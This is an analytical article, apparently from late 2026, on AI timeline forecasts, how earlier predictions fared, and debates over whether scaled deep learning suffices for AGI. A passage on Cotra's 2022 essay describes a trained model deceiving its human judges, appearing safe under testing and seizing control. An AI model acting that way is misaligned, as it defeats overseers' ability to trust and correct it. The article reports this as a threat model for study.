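| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | In 2027 | In 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the dates for the first two 2026 forecasts and attributes the April change mainly to coding agents progressing faster than the forecasters had expected. The change in November was larger than the table suggests, because a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, Lifland had given a 10% chance that even an automated coder would not arrive until after October 2070. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate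 slowdown.

Some press articles still give 2034 as Kokotajlo's forecast. That figure dates from January 2026, and he has since moved his forecasts earlier three times. Even then, he expected automated coding by late 2029, not 2034.

### What changed in November

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their own model's August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three.

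They responded by running several calculations, which mostly gave dates in 2027:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
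| Extending staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only simulations that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

For the last method, the authors run their simulation many times with different assumptions, discard every run that does not show a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, and take the median date from the rest. In most of the remaining runs, AI research skill was already high and growing fast, so they reach the SAR very soon. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later.

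This method depends on METR's estimate being correct and the model's structure being sound. But the structure may be wrong, since the model gave less than a 4% probability to the result it is now matching. The authors looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions. If AI's real contribution is 1.3 times, the method has kept the wrong runs. The other calculations depend less on METR's figure, but two of them use Anthropic's own data or its employees' opinions of their productivity. The agreement among methods is therefore weaker support than five independent measurements would be.

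The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is much closer to AGI than an AI researcher is. In their view, a SAR in 2027 would probably produce AGI soon afterwards.

### Where forecasters disagree

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the implications of METR's report are larger than they first appear. She argues that if capabilities are improving at twice the old rate, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. She did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence.

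Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and that growth in compute has not accelerated. If each contributed half of the old growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double, though she allows for a range of 2 to 3. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has grown faster, labour must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of that range. She raises this to perhaps 10 because a laboratory that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster.

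Kwa's estimate is much lower: doubling research speed would take a labour uplift of about 3.5 times. He uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than experiments, and he doesn't separate out training compute. With Greenblatt's weights, an algorithmic speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would require a labour uplift of 5 to 7 times, so the different meanings of "twice as fast" explain much of the gap.

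Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the match is weak support, because METR had a low opinion of the polls and her own estimate is very uncertain. Her naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year also assumes that the acceleration compounds. Christiano expects very rapid progress too.

Ege Erdil, who has debated Kokotajlo on the subject, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress driven by AI improving AI, before 2029. He expects full automation of work around 2040. He has long argued that AI research needs computing power and experiments as well as clever researchers, so adding only researchers brings diminishing gains. Naam is sceptical because, he says, the longest real research tasks AI completes reliably are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Cunningham's "Cadillac tasks" are another reason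 for doubt, because much of the work AI adds may do little to improve models.

They disagree mainly about whether extra AI labour can keep speeding up research when experiments and good judgement grow more slowly. Kokotajlo and Cotra think am may well be greater than b in the feedback formula, while Erdil thinks labour has too little weight for that. All the figures in METR's report are consistent with Erdil's view, because a pace that has doubled once may stay at that level or fall again.

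The best evidence against him so far is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. The next year should help settle the question. If ideas are getting harder to find, Anthropic will need more and more help from AI just to keep its present pace. If AECI growth kept rising without faster growth in computing power, that would therefore be strong evidence that the loop compounds.

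## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many predictions about AI have now reached their deadlines. Laboratory leaders mostly named dates that were too early, while researchers and forecasting panels mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Almost all the checkable forecasts concern something narrower than AGI, such as a test score, a company's revenue or the share of code that AI writes.

### Forecasts that were too early

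AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions. By mid-August 2026 it had graded five of them, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were predictions by Musk, Amodei, Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". By the end of 2025 an AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as duplicating slides, was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* A system that fails a quarter of such tasks is not smarter than every office worker. jessicata, who checks AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, graded Musk's prediction "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities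 make the prediction hard to judge.

He said "probably", so one miss doesn't count heavily against him. In 2025 he was more confident, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". That forecast can't be judged until the end of 2026, but in August he gave the end of 2027 as the date for superhuman work at anything digital, so he seems to have abandoned the earlier date.

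Amodei predicted in March 2025 that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure it. In a later review, jessicata judged that the prediction was false at its September 2025 deadline and that lines of code are not a relevant measure. One commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is. Another linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. So the forecast probably failed whether or not code is measured in lines.

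Amodei's forecast came close to being true at Anthropic roughly a year after he made it. By the second quarter of 2026, the amount of merged code there had risen eightfold. If staff still wrote as much by hand as before, AI was writing about seven-eighths of the code, or 88%. This is little evidence about the rest of the software industry.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, which is fair for the claim about what companies produce but less clear for the claim about agents joining the workforce. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, while general assistants that book trips or order food struggled to find users. Agents have since become much more capable, as OpenAI's figures for its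 own research tasks show.

How well Hinton's forecast held up depends on how it is tested. In 2016 he said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger tests this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase is strong evidence that his advice was bad. But his forecast was about performance, and a hospital may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do.

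The one forecast that came true was the Olympiad medal, which Google DeepMind's system won with 35 points out of 42. AI Forecast Ledger credits that forecast to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Christiano. However, Yudkowsky may not have been confident, since good odds can make a bet worth taking even if it will probably lose.

Anthropic's main forecast is still unresolved. In 2025 the company expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the definition more precise and put the chance of this at about 6%. In June 2026 Amodei gave mid-2027 to mid-2028 as the likely period, so the company's expected date has slipped by at least several months.

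### Forecasts that were too late

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that he and almost everyone else except company leaders had expected slower progress. He has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
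| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP median) | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most of the panel) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (LEAP medians) | Passed in spring 2026 |
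| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. Researchers expected AI to take almost 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, but it seems to have taken under two. Todd cautions that nobody has formally validated the solution, which could take several years. He also picked out this question because the forecast was so wrong. Researchers did expect some milestones soon. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that in the previous round they gave several at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, including an AI that builds a payment-processing website on its own.

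LEAP's experts did better on a similar question. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, although it came much sooner than the date suggests. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Other forecasts were too early. jessicata records one forecaster who gave a 60% chance of a solution by the end of 2025, about nine months too early. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy", but if the September result is the test, Schmidt was only slightly too early.

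Todd's other figures mostly hold up. He gives a best score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2, which came out that December. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, because even 33% equals the panel's median forecast for 2030.

The time-horizon forecast is a weaker example of a failed long-range forecast than it looks, because the panelists were working from a figure that was out of date almost as soon as they saw it. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them a starting figure of 1.5 hours and collected their answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, by which time some panelists may already have answered. Todd dates the result to April, when Anthropic announced the model.

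Todd's own forecast was an 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of the year, and he considers it on track. This will be hard to confirm because METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, reaching 6 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 24 hours.

Todd links to data for the revenue outcome but not to the panel's original revenue forecast. He also writes that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, but two of those, for time horizons and revenue, concern the end of 2026 and were still open when he scored them. Of the three forecasts whose outcomes he knew, only the one for the share of work done with AI fell within his range. For the other two, both on benchmarks, he had forecast much slower progress than occurred.

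He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step for a model as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the score, are a standard way to put such steps on one scale. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% over 2025, a gain of 3.5 on this scale. Another nine months at the same rate would add 2.6 and bring the score to about 90%, close to the 94% that AI reached in September. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% at the end of December 2024, just after the 2% figure. Starting from 24%, the same method predicts only 55%, so a careful forecaster using it could have come close only by starting from 2%.

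### A survey with a fixed deadline

Some evidence from 2025 doesn't fit Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI on 31 December. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most were early in their careers and interested in AI risk, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

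| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
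| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters got two benchmarks almost exactly right, overestimated one and underestimated two. Their FrontierMath forecast was much more accurate than the one Todd made months later, of 32% by the end of 2026. At least as a group, people who already believed in rapid progress were therefore not too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025.

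Revenue surprised respondents most. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8 times in a year. The writer of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, who took the same survey, also guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. This pattern runs against the common complaint that AI does well on tests but has little practical value.

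### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it gives many numbers for specific dates. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one in exchange for giving people specific claims to examine. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

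The authors grade their scenario by its pace, which is the predicted time divided by the actual time. The scenario had OpenAI's valuation reaching $500 billion in about two months, in June 2025. It took about six months, until October, so the pace was about 2/6, or 0.33.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall AI progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%.

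That 65% depends on several choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The group preferred 65% because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative about progress. The figure for time horizons is also uncertain. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the group's central model trajectory, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

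By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from changes in method. The group dropped the older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had gone badly. It also began to estimate the effect of publicly available AI on research separately from that of internal models. So the two estimates alone don't show how much progress sped up between February and August.

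The predictions of how much AI would speed up software research scored badly in both rounds. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, when the scenario began, so the later gains look small beside the original numbers. In August the group's biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though it wondered whether it had chosen a good measure.

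The scenario's political predictions did worse. The group had predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and the leading American company would be protecting itself against professional criminal hackers. It found no sign of the merger and doubts that the company has this protection. It had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February it estimated the lead at zero to two months.

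Kokotajlo uses this pace to adjust his own forecast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These dates assume that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. But the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and progress on test scores in 2025 is weak evidence of whether that will happen.

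Kokotajlo's earlier record helps his case. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI in a post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which was promoting his next scenario, praises the post as almost entirely right but lists some errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and American limits on chip exports to China also came earlier than he expected. The flood of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear.

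### From test scores to AGI

Forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that someone is right about when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the questions for 2025. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree about AGI partly because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter. They could make the same forecast for every benchmark score and still expect AGI decades apart.

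The published lists are also short, and their compilers choose what goes on them. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Even the record of one hit in five proves little, because if each forecast had a 50% chance of coming true, one or none of the five would come true about 19% of the time (6/32). jessicata found that most of the predictions for 2025 were too optimistic, but noted that people who make striking predictions about the next year are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Todd found the opposite error but looked mainly at panels and surveys, so both could be right about the forecasts they chose.

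Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there has been none. But this was an easier question, because a forecaster could get it right by predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament on existential risks and found that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, and both easily beat educated members of the public. In the AI Digest survey, predicting no change would also have been more accurate than the forecasters on public concern, but much less accurate on every benchmark.

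Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this fairly well, at least for Anthropic. The correction works better for short forecasts than for long ones. It turns Hassabis's October 2026 estimate of two to three years into a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Todd's rule comes from claims about products and test scores, and there is no record to show that the same factor would apply to AGI.

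### Older predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 of these predictions and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and none had come true. This record is less informative than it seems, because every prediction that comes due before human-level AI arrives must fail, whether AI is two years away or two hundred. The failures do show that informed people have often been confident and wrong, which is a good reason to put wide ranges around any date.

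Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected date of death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found practically no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and the wait they predicted. The bias may still affect predictions of technologies that would save people directly, such as copying a mind into a computer.

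Armstrong and Sotala did find a cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95. A date that far away makes a forecaster's work seem important, with little risk that anyone will hold the forecaster to it. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

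When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but they fit the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

The wait that researchers forecast in the AI Impacts surveys more than halved between 2016 and 2024. It would have stayed about the same if they had just kept pushing the date back, so the old joke that AI is always twenty years away doesn't describe recent forecasts well. Many laboratory leaders now give dates less than five years away, so they could be proved wrong soon.

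Armstrong and Sotala also note that people are fairly good at predicting how long work will take when they have seen similar work before, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea, especially if nobody knows what the idea is. Extending a trend in computing power or test scores treats AGI as familiar work. Such a forecast is reliable only if more of the same work is enough to reach AGI, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out the argument for that.

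## Arguments over whether scaled deep learning is enough

The argument that scaling up current training will produce AGI rests on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that neural networks gain the abilities they lack mainly from more computing power, data and weights. Few researchers now think that scaling up today's training would be enough on its own. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, describes a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling would be enough. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether developers can add the missing abilities to existing networks or must build a different kind of system.

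### The case for scaling

The case for sufficiency has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A network can predict many kinds of text very accurately only if it models what produced the text, including facts, physical events and people's reasoning.
2. Its prediction error falls at a predictable rate as developers add weights, data and computing power.
3. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task teaches the network to use that knowledge to reach goals, including on tasks it has not practised.
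4. Therefore, enough of both kinds of training will produce a system that matches people across cognitive work.

In support of the first premise, Sutskever used to give the example of a detective novel that ends just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the next word well, a network has to follow the clues. It could rely on crude statistics if it only had to be fairly accurate on many kinds of text, or on memorisation if it only had to be very accurate on one narrow kind, but neither would make it very accurate on every kind.

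But a network learns whatever lowers its error, which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar problems. Text also leaves out much of what people knew when they acted. For example, doctors might prescribe an antibiotic only after seeing signs of bacterial infection that they don't write down. In their records, a prescription is then good evidence of bacterial infection. A model trained on these records might prescribe the antibiotic itself and then treat its own choice as evidence that the patient has the infection. Genewein and colleagues include this kind of self-delusion among the problems that might invalidate training on large collections of existing data. Reinforcement learning could correct it, because the model would learn from the results of its own choices.

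The third premise is the weakest because developers can't easily reward good work on tasks where success is hard to judge. The conclusion also depends on money, chips and data lasting long enough, which none of the premises covers.

### What the pretraining scaling law predicts

The second premise has the most evidence behind it. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted this formula to the results of many training runs:

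L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average prediction error, N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the network became, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The researchers estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

They used the formula to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its predicted error is about 1.94. A network with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would need about a hundred times as much computing power, and its predicted error is about 1.81. This would lower the perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, from about 6.9 to 6.1.

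To use more computing power efficiently, developers increase the number of weights in a network and the amount of text it trains on together, so four times the computing power calls for about twice the text. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the demand for text would double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten years. They cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

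Developers hope to get around this by training on text that models write. Networks that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse, but the training works better if the developer first uses extra computing power to improve the output. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by training on games it played against itself, using search to find better moves than the network alone would have chosen. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that developers could still get more out of existing data and architectures.

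Even if the formula keeps working, nobody can use it to predict which abilities will appear. L is the average error over all tokens, most of which depend on grammar and common phrases. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a hard reasoning problem, and a larger network gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. That large gain in reasoning would lower L by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, and slightly better prediction of punctuation could lower L by the same amount.

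Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as networks grow, although part of this may come from how researchers score them. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. At 95% a step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Researchers who measured accuracy on each step could therefore anticipate a jump that looks abrupt in the final scores.

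### Cotra's argument from human feedback

The best-known detailed account of how human feedback could produce AGI-level systems is Cotra's 2022 *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It describes a method she called human feedback on diverse tasks. She thought this was the most straightforward way to build transformative AI with very little technical innovation.

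Cotra imagines a company training a model to do everything a scientist can do at a desk. After the usual pretraining and imitation, the company uses reinforcement learning to train the model on a wide range of hard tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice, and rewards behaviour that people judge desirable. She argues that a model that must do well on varied tasks would develop a broad understanding of the world and an ability to make creative long-term plans.

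All these techniques already existed in 2022. Cotra thought a team with enough computing power and money for human labour might be able to start straight away, because the task would be enormous but wouldn't require anything fundamentally new.

Her method is somewhat broader than the one in the strict claim. The people who set the rewards can rely on an automatic measure, such as a game score or a program's speed, which covers some of what developers now call RLVR. She assumed that the method would scale far enough and explicitly did not defend that assumption, so her post describes clearly how the strict claim could be true but gives little argument that it is. At the time, she put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years at more than 5%, but expected it to come more slowly and from more specialised models.

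Cotra argued that a model able to do all this would understand how its training works, including the mistakes its human judges tend to make. It would sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, so training would push it to deceive them when that works. The company could remove every kind of bad behaviour it knew how to test for, and the model would look safe in everyday use. Once many copies were doing research that people could no longer follow, seizing control might serve the model's goals better than continuing to please its judges. Cotra's main conclusion was that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead and took only basic precautions. Of the three claims about training, she assumed something close to the strict claim and argued that the alignment claim would then be false.

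### World models and planning

LeCun thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for planning. Someone who wants to get a sofa through a doorway can imagine turning it and see where it would get stuck. LeCun argues that an intelligent machine needs a world model that similarly predicts the result of each possible action, so it can compare plans before acting. He expects such models to learn from video and other sensory data, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

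He has also argued that errors build up in any system that writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of being right. With e at 0.1% and n at 5,000, this is less than 1%. But a model can correct its earlier errors, and RLVR rewards it for doing so. If it fixed 99 of every 100 errors, the chance would rise to about 95%. The growth of METR's time horizons shows that errors do not make long tasks hopeless.

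The argument about world models is harder to answer. A network trained on text must model the world to some extent, but its model could be detailed for software and still poor for physical objects such as sofas. Genewein and colleagues consider robust world models an open research problem and say they may emerge from training or may need to be built in. Developers can also train similar networks on video. LeCun's objection applies to both the strict and the broad claim, though it matters less if AGI only has to do desk work.

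### Human judgement as a ceiling

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls one of the field's founding fathers, object to relying on human judgement. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. *deepmind built an ai that invents* quotes them as saying that imitating people "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence".

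Silver and Sutton argue that when people judge ideas before anyone has tried them, a model cannot be rewarded for a good idea that its judges fail to appreciate. For example, if chemists rated a model's proposals for new battery materials, they would give a low rating to one that would work for reasons no chemist yet understands, and training would make similar proposals rarer. If the reward depended on a laboratory test instead, that proposal would earn it. Silver and Sutton also warn, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, that a fixed method of generating training data would soon become too easy for an improving agent.

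One reply is that people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced, such as a short proof of a hard theorem. This raises the limit that human feedback places on a model but doesn't remove it. The objection is therefore serious for the strict claim, but it doesn't apply to the broad claim, which allows rewards from experiments and other outcomes. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing against itself, and it found a move that a human player had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program could play millions of games quickly. A model that had to test its ideas in a chemistry laboratory would learn much more slowly.

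Sutton himself goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, where he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. This argument also applies to the broad claim if developers train a network once and then freeze it.

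Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually work best. Genewein and colleagues point out that computing power alone is not enough even in chess, where programs improved by searching more cleverly.

### Generalization and the cost of practice

Sutskever's main objection is that models generalize much less well than people do. In November 2025 he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a better career from a student who did nearly as well after only 100 hours. He described the years from about 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by making them larger, and he expects a return to research, now with much bigger computers.

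Developers can make up for a model's slow learning by giving it more practice. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person, but ten thousand copies can practise at once, it will still learn the skill sooner, and every copy will then have it. This works for programming, where developers can generate millions of exercises, but not for a new disease or an unprecedented lawsuit, where there is almost nothing to practise on. Sutskever's objection applies to both claims, and it is most serious for definitions of AGI that require original work.

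Karpathy makes a related point about reinforcement learning. In October 2025 he complained that a model may write a very long solution and get a single reward at the end. If the answer is right, training makes every step in the solution more likely, including the wrong turns. Information theory gives a limit on what the model can learn from one attempt. A result that is a success with probability p and otherwise a failure carries

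−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, which is never more than one bit. At a 50% success rate it is one bit, at 5% about 0.29 bits and at 0.1% about 0.01. A human comparison of two answers also gives at most one bit, so RLHF does not escape the problem.

This objection is about the computing power required, and it applies to every kind of reinforcement learning. Pretraining reduces the requirement by giving the model a reasonable chance of success before reinforcement learning begins. The single bit also concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve, whereas most of what a network learns from text has little to do with any one task. Genewein and colleagues report that later training, often on artificial reinforcement learning tasks, has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining or more, so developers evidently think it is worthwhile. But if an attempt takes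 a hundred times as long and still ends in a single reward, the developer uses roughly a hundred times as much computing power to get that reward. Karpathy's objection therefore matters most for training on projects that take weeks or months.

### Unreliable reasoning

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks learn patterns close to their training examples instead of general rules. He expects them to fail when someone changes a problem in a way that wouldn't trouble a person who understood it. He proposes combining networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables, as ordinary computer programs do.

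Hassabis sees a similar weakness but draws a milder conclusion. He said in February 2026 that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary problems wrong if they are worded in a certain way (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). Human experts don't usually fail at easy versions of problems in their own field. He called this unevenness "jagged intelligence" and said a truly general system should not have it.

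Supporters of scaling reply that such failures have become less common with each generation of models. A model can also write a program to do any steps that need exact rules. Marcus thinks this supports his view, because the program is a symbolic system. His objection applies to both the strict and the broad claim if the network has to reason reliably by itself, but it is much weaker if tools count as part of the system.

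### Learning after training

People usually get much better at a new job over their first months, but a language model does not, because its developer freezes its weights before release. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning (the ability to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge) a "huge huge problem" and predicted that developers would not solve it within a few years. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agreed. Hassabis also names it as a gap, describing current models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

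Developers can't simply leave a network's weights unfrozen. The network stores what it knows across many shared weights, so changing them to teach it something new can suddenly destroy what it learned before. Researchers noticed this "catastrophic forgetting" in small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer explains that the brain handles the problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

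Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that developers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Sutton, a sharp critic of language models, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But a version of *From AGI to ASI* that cites results from October 2026 still lists continual learning as a large open problem, so Douglas's prediction will probably turn out to be wrong.

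Models can already make up for some of the lack of continual learning by keeping notes and rereading them. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but less well for skills such as playing the violin, which people can't learn from notes alone. If notes and long inputs are enough, the objection fails against both the strict and the broad claim. If AGI requires changing the weights during use, the strict claim is false, and whether the broad claim is also false depends on how much the method can change before it counts as a new recipe.

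### What would settle the dispute

Most of these objections are specific enough to test. For each one, the table gives one result that would count against it and one that would support it.

| Objection | Claims it applies to | Evidence against the objection | Evidence for the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
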